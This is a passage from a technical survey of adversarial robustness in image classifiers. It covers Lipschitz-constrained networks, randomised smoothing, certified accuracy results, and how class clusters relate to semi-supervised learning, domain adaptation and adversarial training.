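Zhang and colleagues' result for an input-gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 fits this weakness. The penalised network had a clean accuracy of 95.3% and a robust accuracy of 0% under the 20-step attack. But an ordinary network of the same design had the same clean accuracy, so the penalty may have been too weak to change much, and a heavier one might still help.

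Local linearity regularisation addresses the curvature that these penalties miss. It measures the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line estimate anywhere in the ball:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

In the two-pixel example γ is 2, so the hidden curve is penalised. But a loss that rises in a straight line from 0.1 at the centre to 2.1 at the edge has a γ of zero, although the prediction changes from right to wrong. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* therefore also penalises the size of δ·∇L(x), the linear estimate of the change in loss. The loss anywhere in the ball differs from the loss at the centre by at most γ plus the largest size of this estimate, so the loss is nearly constant if both are small. Training with these penalties doesn't guarantee a nearly constant loss, because γ is found with an attack, which may miss the largest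 gap.

For the original "cat" curve, γ is 0.20, the same as the divergence penalty. The two are always equal for a two-class model with a linear score, but they differ in a deep network, where the score can be nonlinear.

### Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers

All of these penalties act at the training images, so a network can satisfy them and still have scores that change quickly around a new image. A limit on the slope of the whole network applies to every input. It also makes the safe radius m / (√2 × L) usable, where m is the lead of the top score and L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores.

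The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. If each of ten layers can double the distance between two inputs, the product is 1,024, and even a lead of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.007. If each layer has a constant of 1, so does the network, and the certified radius is

r = m / √2

A lead of 10 would then guarantee a radius of about 7, but in practice leads are far smaller in such a network because its scores cannot change quickly. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a lead of 10.2, but the boundary is only about 0.07 away. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24.

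A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Designers usually choose orthogonal matrices, which leave every length unchanged. Layers that shrink distances would also be safe, but ten layers that each shrink them by 10% would leave only 35% of the original distance between two classes. Standard activation functions such as the rectified linear unit already have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

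Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal or close to it:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls W towards an orthogonal matrix, but it rarely gets there exactly, so the bound is not strict.
- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into a permitted matrix, for example by dividing a matrix by its largest singular value.
- The optimiser can restrict each update so that an orthogonal matrix stays orthogonal.

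An ordinary network can increase its lead by multiplying all its scores by ten, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network has to move the decision boundary away from the data. One common loss encourages this by subtracting √2 × ε from the true class's score before applying softmax. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 the offset is 0.20, so the loss treats a correctly classified image with a lead of 0.1 as misclassified by 0.1. A related setting, the temperature, smooths the loss. Brau and colleagues note that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

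The approach does not suit every architecture. Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies its input by quantities that depend on that same input. Replacements exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Errors in the software can also invalidate a certificate. Researchers who formally verified a certification program found flaws in the reference code of an existing method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. Stopping power iteration early can also cause errors, because it approaches the largest singular value from below and so underestimates L and overstates the certified radius.

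### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for any classifier, whatever its layers. It builds a new, smoothed classifier from the old one by taking a vote:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and record the classifier's label.
2. Repeat this thousands of times and answer with the most common label.
3. Compute a lower bound p on that label's true share of the vote, usually with 99.9% confidence.
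4. If p is above one half, certify the radius r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If the winner's share p_a and the runner-up's share p_b are both known, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)). Both formulas give the same radius when there are only two classes.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 90%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and no change with a smaller ℓ2 length can alter the smoothed classifier's label. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, typically has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than forty times the certified radius.

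The guarantee works because a small shift of the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most copies of the shifted image could equally have come from the original, so the two votes must be similar. Brau and colleagues show that the guarantee is also a Lipschitz bound. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, a class's share of the vote has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however erratic the original classifier is. At worst, moving the image in the example by 0.32 lowers the winner's share from 90% to 74%, and moving it by 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Only the label is constant within the certified radius, and only for the smoothed classifier. The original classifier may still have adversarial examples right next to the image.

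The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 99.93%, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. A larger radius requires either many more samples or more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, show how steep this trade-off is. They tested a method that first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 86.6% on CIFAR-10 and certified 57.0% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 48.0%, and the classifier certified 19.3% at a radius of 1.0.

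Sun and colleagues choose the noise level σ separately for each image, from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The guarantee holds only if this choice is also locally constant, because otherwise an attacker could change the noise level as well as the label. They therefore use a second smoothed classifier to pick σ and certify a radius within which the choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the label.

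One classifier can then cover small and large radii, but a single fixed noise level remains competitive. With σ = 0.5 for every image, clean accuracy was 73.5% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49.5%. The adaptive method scored lower on both, at 70.5% and 45.3%, even after further training. It did better only at large radii. At 1.75, for example, it certified 8.8% of images, while the fixed classifier certified none because of the sampling limit.

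### The best certified results of 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee that the label stays the same within a chosen radius. It should always appear next to clean accuracy because, as *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a certificate for every radius.

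The strongest Lipschitz-based results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their network keeps its matrices orthogonal by restricting how they are updated, and replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. The design made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

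Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improve a smoothing method that combines a diffusion model with a classifier. The diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. The researchers search for noise that makes these errors most harmful and train the classifier on the resulting images.

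| Data and source | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.25 | 75.2% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
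| ImageNet, Sun and colleagues, fixed σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |

These figures are much better than earlier ones. In 2021, a leading Lipschitz network certified 61.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.14 and had a clean accuracy of 74.6%. The original 2019 smoothing method certified 22% at a radius of 1.0. Part of the recent gain comes from extra training images made by a diffusion model. Without them, the best clean accuracy that Hu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is 85.0%, with 73.2% certified at 0.14.

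At a radius of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network and smoothing certify similar shares of images, but the Lipschitz network has much higher clean accuracy. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing is far ahead on both measures. Smoothing can use large pretrained classifiers and diffusion models, whereas a Lipschitz network needs special layers throughout.

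Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% for smoothing has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Their comparison leaves out DensePure, a 2022 method that cleans each noisy copy several times and takes a vote. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists ImageNet results at two radii, and at the smaller one DensePure reaches 67.0% and the standard diffusion method 54.3%. DensePure took about twelve times as long as smoothing without a diffusion model.

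Small test sets are common because each smoothing certificate takes a long time to compute. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 samples, and 23 seconds for their adaptive version. A Lipschitz network needs a single pass. Hu and colleagues also object that a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false, usually below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. Their own guarantee cannot be false in theory, but they train with low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues caution that the guarantee's validity then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

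*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to avoid the sampling by calculating the effect of the noise through a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10 it reports certified accuracies of 86.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3.0, where the best older method in its comparison reaches 29.2%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because an ℓ1 radius limits the sum of all the pixel changes. The smoothing guarantee also requires a lower bound on the vote, and a linear approximation of the network can overestimate the vote. Without a proof that rules this out, the results are not guarantees in the same sense.

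### What each method holds constant

The penalties encourage smoothness around training images but provide no guarantee for new images. The certified methods compute a separate radius for each new image, and that radius may be zero.

| Method | Output held constant | Region | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | Class probabilities, approximately | ℓ2 ball around each training image, labelled or not | None |
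| TRADES | Class probabilities, approximately | Perturbation ball around each training image | None |
| Input-gradient penalty | Loss, approximately | Immediate surroundings of each training image | None |
| Jacobian penalty | Scores, approximately | Immediate surroundings of each training image | None |
| Local linearity regularisation | None from linearity alone; the loss, approximately, with the added slope penalty | Perturbation ball around each training image | None |
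| 1-Lipschitz network | Label | ℓ2 ball of radius m / √2 around any image | Certain, if the arithmetic is sound |
| Randomised smoothing | Label of the smoothed classifier | ℓ2 ball of radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) around any image | Usually 99.9% confidence |

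## From constant predictions in small balls to constant predictions across a class cluster

A perturbation ball is tiny compared with the spread of images in a class. Even if a network's label is constant inside the ball around each training image, it can change between the balls. Whether one label extends through a whole class depends on how closely the training images are packed and how the network behaves between them.

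### Clusters and surfaces

A class cluster is a dense group of inputs that share a label. In *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) state the cluster assumption, which is that the data form separate clusters and that inputs in the same cluster belong to the same class. Researchers usually credit the assumption to Olivier Chapelle and Alexander Zien, who used it in 2005 to classify data with few labels. If the assumption holds, the best decision boundary runs through regions with few data points. Unlabelled images are then useful because they show where the dense regions are, and a few labels may be enough to identify the class of each region.

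*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) similarly places each class on its own manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Photographs of cats, for example, vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. A classifier can be right everywhere on this surface and still be wrong just beside it. An attacker can start from any point on the surface and move up to a distance ε in any direction, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface.

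### Overlapping balls on a line

Suppose the training inputs from one class lie along a line, and the network's label is constant within ε of each. If neighbours are 1.5ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them overlap by 0.5ε. A point in the overlap has only one label, so the two balls must have the same label. The same argument applies to each neighbouring pair, so the whole chain has one label, however long it is, and a single labelled input would determine it.

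If neighbours are 3ε apart, a gap of width ε separates each ball from the next, and the decision boundary can pass through it. When every input is labelled "cat", the network can still predict "dog" in part of each gap. When only the first input is labelled, the prediction can change to "dog" in the first gap and stay "dog" for the rest of the line.

The argument requires exactly constant labels, which adversarial training does not always achieve even around the training points. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, trained a network with TRADES on a simple two-dimensional problem, and its decision boundary still crossed some of the training balls.

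Approximately constant probabilities are not enough either, because small changes add up. Suppose the probability of "cat" differs by at most 2 percentage points between the centre of a ball and any other point in it. The probabilities at two neighbouring centres can then differ by up to 4 points. After twelve links, the probability could fall from 98% to 50%.

In more than one dimension, balls can cover a whole surface and still miss most of the tube around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell place training points on a flat two-dimensional sheet in a square grid with spacing √2. Balls of radius 1 around these points just cover the sheet. The centre of each grid square lies exactly on the edge of the nearest four balls, so moving from there perpendicular to the sheet leaves every ball. If the sheet lies in a space of d dimensions, their bound implies that the balls fill at most π/d of the tube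 of radius 1 around the sheet, which is 26% for d = 12 and 0.6% for d = 502.

### How far apart real images are

With the usual ℓ∞ radius of ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10, two balls touch only if their centres are within 2ε, or about 0.063, of each other. Two published results together show that most test images have no training image of their own class that close.

Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from the nearest training image of a different class. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the closest training image. Under the ℓ∞ norm it got 81.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. They label this figure "accuracy" in their table, but describe a high error rate in their text. Each misclassified image is closest to a training image of another class,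 so every training image of its own class is also at least 0.220 away, which is 3.5 times 2ε. By the same reasoning, at least 21% of MNIST digits are at least 0.81 from any training image of their own class, while 2ε is 0.6 for the common radius of 0.3.

The ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of how similar two images are, because a single pixel can determine the distance. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) notes that the ℓ∞ distance between two images is nearly always close to 1. But this norm also defines the attacker's ball, so it is the right one for checking whether the balls around two images touch.

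Larger balls would not solve the problem. Joining two images that are 0.22 apart takes a radius of 0.11, but the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are only 0.212 apart, so balls of that radius around them would overlap too.

More data would eventually close the gaps. Hagai and Weiss prove that if the classes are separated, a nearest-neighbour classifier becomes fully robust on test inputs as the number of training examples goes to infinity, because the distance to the nearest example of the same class goes to zero. But the amount needed may be enormous. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's grid, the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface. If images of a class varied in only ten independent ways, shrinking the distances by a factor of 3.5 would require 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000, times as many images.

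### What carries a label across the gaps

Adversarially trained networks nevertheless do much better than training on isolated balls would suggest. The TRADES network described earlier had a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. Since at least 81.8% of the test images lie about seven radii or more from every training image, at least 38% of the test set must be both that far away and correctly classified under attack. Training did not cover the balls around these images, yet the attack failed to change the network's predictions there. The network uses the same parameters for every input, so flattening its output around one cat image also changes its output around others.

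This kind of interpolation is less reliable further from the data. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) measured how far test images lay from the training set in a space of learned features. Attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded much more often for the more distant images.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) tested interpolation on two parallel sheets, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart. The training points formed the grid described above, and the test points were the centres of its squares. A step from a test point towards the other sheet therefore immediately leaves every ball of radius 1 around a training point. Averaged over a range of attack sizes, adversarial training was still 94% accurate when the space had 10 dimensions beyond those of the sheet, and 87% accurate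 when it had 500. The attacks were simple gradient methods, so stronger ones might lower these figures.

Their own method removes the gaps by replacing each ball with a Voronoi cell, which contains every point closer to that training input than to any other. In practice, they let the attack move anywhere closer to the training input than to nearby inputs of other classes. Average accuracy on the sheets rose to 99% and 92%. On MNIST, the method reached 76.3% accuracy under attacks of size 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a network adversarially trained for a radius of 0.3.

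On CIFAR-10, it matched the average accuracy of adversarial training, with lower clean accuracy but better results against large perturbations. The nearest-neighbour classifier's failure suggests why. If most test images lie closest to a training image of the wrong class, the region around a training cat contains many dogs, and labelling the whole region "cat" would be a mistake.

### Virtual adversarial training on unlabelled images

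Virtual adversarial training can use the dense regions directly, because its penalty on changes in the predicted probabilities needs no labels. In semi-supervised learning, only a few training images have labels. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) lists the method's test accuracy in this setting as 98.6% on MNIST with 100 labels and 85.1% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000. The ladder network, an earlier method, reached 79.6% on the same CIFAR-10 task.

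Kim and colleagues also explain how such a penalty can push the boundary out of dense regions. They consider the set of all inputs where the most probable class leads every other by more than some amount a. This clear region splits into separate pieces, each belonging to one class. If few inputs fall outside it, the cluster assumption essentially holds. In place of the actual penalty, they use the share of inputs in the clear region whose label changes somewhere within ε. (Their printed formula has the label change everywhere in the ball, which is impossible because the ball includes the input itself.) The proof then has four steps:

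1. The Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class at each input, has a penalty of zero if ε is small enough, because its boundary lies outside the clear region.
2. Any other classifier that minimises the penalty must also reach zero, so its boundary stays at least ε away from the clear region.
3. Its label is therefore constant on each piece.
4. The labelled examples decide which label each piece gets. With enough of them, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on these examples gives every piece the same label as the Bayes classifier.

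The chance that the last step fails falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples. The proof is a version of the chaining argument with a ball around every input in the clear region. Real training uses balls only around the images in the dataset, so the boundary can still pass between the balls. The practical penalty also only approximates this yes-or-no test.

Kim and colleagues improved the method in two ways. They check both the estimated worst direction and its opposite, which the original shortcut does not distinguish, and keep the one with the larger divergence. They also move each image somewhat further in the worst direction and train the network to assign the result to an extra "none of these" class. Most of these artificial points end up near the boundary, and the extra class pulls the boundary towards regions with little data. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.3% with 20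 MNIST labels, but only from 85.1% to 85.3% with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

### Confidence without smoothness: VADA and DIRT-T

Shu and colleagues applied the cluster assumption to domain adaptation, where one collection of images (the source) has labels and a different one (the target) has none. For example, the source might be handwritten digits and the target photographs of house numbers. Their method, VADA, combines four terms:

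- the classification loss on the source images;
- a loss that makes the internal features of the two collections hard to tell apart;
- the virtual adversarial penalty, on the target images and in some tasks on the source images too;
- the entropy of the predictions on the target images.

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain a prediction is. For two classes, it is 0.69 when both have a probability of 50% and 0.06 when one has 99%. Lowering it makes the network more confident on the target images, which should move the decision boundary away from them.

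Shu and colleagues, like Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio before them, warn that minimising entropy fails if predictions can change abruptly near a data point. Suppose a target image sits at x = 0.41 on the "cat" curve, to the right of the boundary at 0.4. The probability of "cat" is 55% and the entropy is 0.69. Making the curve 100 times as steep lowers the entropy almost to zero but leaves the boundary only 0.01 away.

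The virtual adversarial penalty rules out this solution. A ball of radius 0.08 around the image reaches x = 0.33, where the steep curve predicts "dog" with near certainty and the divergence is about 140. A flat curve would remove the divergence but leave the entropy high. Training has to move the boundary out of the ball to make both small.

A boundary that suits the source may still cut through clusters in the target. A second stage, DIRT-T, therefore starts from the VADA network and continues training on the target images alone, using the entropy and smoothness terms. It also penalises changes from the predictions of an earlier version of the network, so the boundary moves in small steps. When Shu and colleagues removed this penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately in adapting from STL-10, another collection of small photographs, to CIFAR-10.

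### Training on mixtures of images

VADA's penalty still acts only inside balls. Mao, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend it to the space between training points. They choose two images and a random weight λ between 0 and 1, and blend the images pixel by pixel:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

They then blend the network's predictions for the two images in the same proportions and penalise the divergence between this blend and the network's prediction at x̃. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 99% for both images, the target is 99% at every point between them. On the line with inputs 3ε apart, this would close the gaps. Between a cat and a dog, however, the penalty favours a gradual change.

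In their preferred version, Mao and colleagues blend the class scores and then apply softmax. Suppose the score for "cat" is 10 higher than the score for "dog" at one end and 10 lower at the other. A quarter of the way from the cat, blending the probabilities gives "cat" about 75%, but blending the scores gives it 99.3%. Blending the scores therefore comes much closer to a constant prediction on each side of a sharp boundary. It also made training more stable. When models were adapted from MNIST to house numbers without normalising the images, two of the ten runs that blended probabilities ended below 20% accuracy after DIRT-T, while the worst run that blended scores reached 76.6%.

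The table gives accuracy on the target's test images after normalisation, which evens out brightness and contrast. SVHN is the collection of house numbers.

| Source → target | Source training only | VADA without the virtual adversarial penalty | VADA | VADA, then DIRT-T | VADA with virtual mixup | VADA with virtual mixup, then DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 76.5% | 85.2% | 95.1% |
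| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0% | 79.1% | 78.3% | – | 81.3% | – |

Smoothness around the training points helped in three of these four tasks and slightly hurt in the fourth. Extending it to the space between points helped more. From MNIST to SVHN, virtual mixup without the virtual adversarial penalty reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the penalty without mixup. Part of that gain may come from a heavier weight on the target terms. Mao and colleagues could use this weight because mixup kept training stable, whereas VADA collapsed at the same weight.

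These results from 2018 and 2019 measure clean accuracy. They show that the cluster assumption can help a network label new images, but not whether the labels survive an attack. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) describes later work, including methods such as FixMatch, which train a network on its own answers for unlabelled images, and a 2021 extension of virtual adversarial training that selects a few target images for people to label. According to Rangwani, the general trend by then was to fine-tune a model pre-trained without labels.

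### When clusters and classes do not match

If two classes overlap, the best boundary may run through the densest part of the data. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 and +1. Their combined density is highest at 0, where the Bayes classifier puts its boundary and achieves an accuracy of 84%. Moving the boundary to 3, where there is little data, would lower accuracy to 51%. The theorem of Kim and colleagues does not rule out a best boundary through dense data here, because it covers only the clear region and many inputs fall outside it.

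A class made up of several clusters needs labels in each of them. If a class has ten equally common clusters and 20 labelled images chosen at random, each cluster has a 12% chance of getting no label. The network may give an unlabelled cluster the wrong label, and a penalty on local changes would help spread the mistake through the cluster. Virtual adversarial training reached only 67.0% on MNIST with 20 labels. Most of that shortfall must have a cause other than too few labels per cluster, because the improved method of Kim and colleagues reached 96.3% with the same number of labels.

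Mixing images can fail even when each class forms a single connected cluster. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a test problem in which one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding circle of radius 3. The straight line between two opposite points on the outer circle crosses the inner circle twice. Virtual mixup would penalise the network for giving the correct answer at those crossings.

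An attacker may also find errors without leaving the cluster. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe an earlier experiment with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves, whereas in the picture of separate surfaces they lie in the many directions that lead off the surface. When adversarial examples lie on the surface, the boundary cuts into the cluster somewhere between the training points, and a small step along the surface can cross it. A penalty that keeps the boundary a distance ε from each training point will not prevent these errors if they lie in the gaps between those points.

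## How class clusters look inside adversarially trained networks

The final layer of a network separates classes using internal features rather than raw pixels. Two photographs of cats can have very different pixel values but similar features, so a class whose images are scattered across the input space may still form a tight cluster inside the network. Adversarial training changes how these clusters are arranged. Some researchers think the new arrangement may help explain why the networks are robust, and a few have tried to impose it directly.

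### Blocks of related classes

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, compared how networks with and without adversarial training treat related classes. They first made each trained network linear by removing its activation functions and the layers that rescale its features, and by replacing max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. Each class score is then a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. For CIFAR-10 this gives ten weight vectors, one per class, with 3,072 entries each.

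They then computed the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After adversarial training, the classes formed two blocks, one of aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries, and the other of the six kinds of animal. The cosines were close to 1 within a block and close to −1 between blocks. Networks with standard training showed no such pattern.

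The agreement within each block is the more informative part of this result. When a softmax classifier trains, the changes to its final layer's weight vectors cancel out across the classes, so the vectors sum to roughly zero. If they form two tight groups, those groups must point in opposite directions.

The stripped network is not the one that classifies the images, and Bai and colleagues offer only an intuition for why its vectors should reflect the original. As a check, they trained a model that was linear from the start. Adversarial training produced blocks there too, which shows that the stripping did not create the pattern. The linear model was a poor classifier under either training method. Its clean accuracy was 29.2% after adversarial training and 39.5% after standard training, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 20.8% and 4.4%, respectively.

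The linear model also suggests why blocks might help. The lead of "cat" over "dog" and the amount an attacker can reduce it both depend on the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If these vectors are nearly the same, the attacker can reduce the lead only slightly, but the lead on an unmodified image is also small.

In the original, non-linear networks, adversarial training also moved the average features of related classes closer together. Attacks on an adversarially trained network often turned one animal into another, but their success rate in turning vehicles into animals, or animals into vehicles, could drop almost to zero. The coarse label "animal" can therefore stay constant throughout a ball around an image even when the label "cat" changes.

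Bai and colleagues then added a penalty to adversarial training that pulls the scores of classes in the same block towards a shared average. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, and accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 50.1% to 52.5%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, from 46.6% to 47.2%. They highlight a gain of 1.3 points, but that figure compares the networks at the end of training, when both had become less robust.

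The blocks brought a clearer benefit in another experiment, where the networks had to name the broad category of images from subclasses missing from their training data. One network design was correct on 80.8% of images after standard training, 82.5% after adversarial training and 84.8% after adversarial training with the penalty. The three training methods ranked in the same order for two other designs. The images were unmodified, so these figures concern the quality of the features more than their robustness.

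### Neural collapse

Networks trained without any defence also form tight clusters. If training continues long after a network labels every training image correctly, the features of each class shrink towards their mean. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The class means also spread out evenly around their common centre, as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two means, measured from that centre, approaches 96.4 degrees. The network then in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

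Neural collapse did not protect networks from adversarial attack in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), although early work had claimed that it made them more robust. Su and colleagues trained networks until they collapsed, then attacked the training images within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the clusters, but the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and moved the features close to the direction of another class's mean, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping".

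Neural collapse determines how the clusters are arranged, but not how far a small change in the pixels can move an image's features. If two class means are 10 apart, features that start at one mean must move at least 5 before the other is nearer. If the features can change by up to 100 per unit of input distance, an input change of 0.05 could be enough. Halving that maximum rate would double the guaranteed radius without making the clusters any tighter.

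Adversarially trained networks also showed neural collapse. Their clean and attacked training images gathered around the same class means, although the attacked ones were more spread out. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean gave a robust classifier. This is partly expected, because these networks had learned to label all the attacked training images correctly. The collapse did not carry over to test images, where it was even weaker than in networks with standard training.

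TRADES, which penalises differences between predicted probabilities, did not lead to neural collapse. Su and colleagues found that, by their measure, the features within a class were about ten times as spread out as after adversarial training, even though both parts of the TRADES loss approached zero. They conclude that a network can be robust without neural collapse. The result fits the TRADES objective, which puts no direct limit on the features.

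In undefended networks, the damage from an attack builds up from layer to layer. Su and colleagues took features from early layers and assigned each attacked image to the nearest class mean. This correctly labelled about 40% of the images, although the full network got all of them wrong. However, the attack was aimed at the full network, and one aimed at the simpler classifier might fool it more often.

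### Local and global compactness

Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, tried to stop this drift by adding penalties on the features f(x) at an intermediate layer. Their local compactness penalty is the average distance between the features of an image x and those of its adversarial version x′:

average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

They worried that this alone might let the features of a class scatter across the whole space. Their global compactness penalty therefore compares different training images:

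average of w · ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖

The weight w is 1 for two images of the same class, which pulls them together, and about −0.01 for two images of different classes, which weakly pushes them apart. A third component applies the cluster assumption to the remaining layers, using the entropy and smoothness penalties from VADA.

The table shows the MNIST results as Bui and colleagues added the components one at a time. The attack took 40 steps within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.325, slightly larger than the 0.3 used in training.

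| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 99.27% | 88.1% |
| Adversarial, local compactness | 99.41% | 91.4% |
| Adversarial, local and global compactness | 99.35% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, all three components | 99.36% | 95.0% |

Local compactness added 3.3 points under attack, global compactness another 3.1, and the cluster assumption 0.4. The comparison doesn't include a network with global compactness alone, so the 3.1-point gain may depend on local compactness already being present.

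On CIFAR-10, all the components together raised a small network's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 33.1% to 37.7%. They raised a larger network's accuracy under the attack only from 44.1% to 44.7% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Adding the components to TRADES on the larger network raised accuracy under attack more, from 37.5% to 40.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 83.3% to 82.0%.

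A low local compactness penalty does not necessarily mean that the features are stable. If a network halves all its features and doubles the weights that the next layer applies to them, the penalty halves but every prediction stays the same. A fair measure has to compare how far the features move with how far apart they are.

### Classes made of several clusters

Global compactness treats each class as a single cluster, but a class such as "animal" contains many distinct kinds. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, show mathematically how a network can become fragile by lumping such clusters together. Their data come from a simple model:

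1. There are k cluster centres in a space of d dimensions. Each has length √d and is at right angles to all the others.
2. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters.
3. To generate an input, pick a cluster at random and add independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to every coordinate of its centre.
4. The training label gives the class but not the cluster.

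Li and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, half of which add to the score for the positive class and half of which subtract from it. They prove that gradient descent from small random weights brings the weights of every positive unit close to a multiple of the average of the positive cluster centres. The same holds for the negative units and the negative centres. They call this feature averaging.

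The resulting network classifies almost every clean input correctly, but an attack with an ℓ2 radius on the order of √(d/k) reduces its accuracy almost to zero. A network with one unit for each cluster could withstand attacks with a radius on the order of √d, which is √k times as large.

The smaller radius follows from a short calculation if we ignore the noise. Let S₊ be the sum of the positive centres and S₋ the sum of the negative ones. Apart from a constant factor, the averaging network's score is

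max(0, S₊·x) − max(0, S₋·x)

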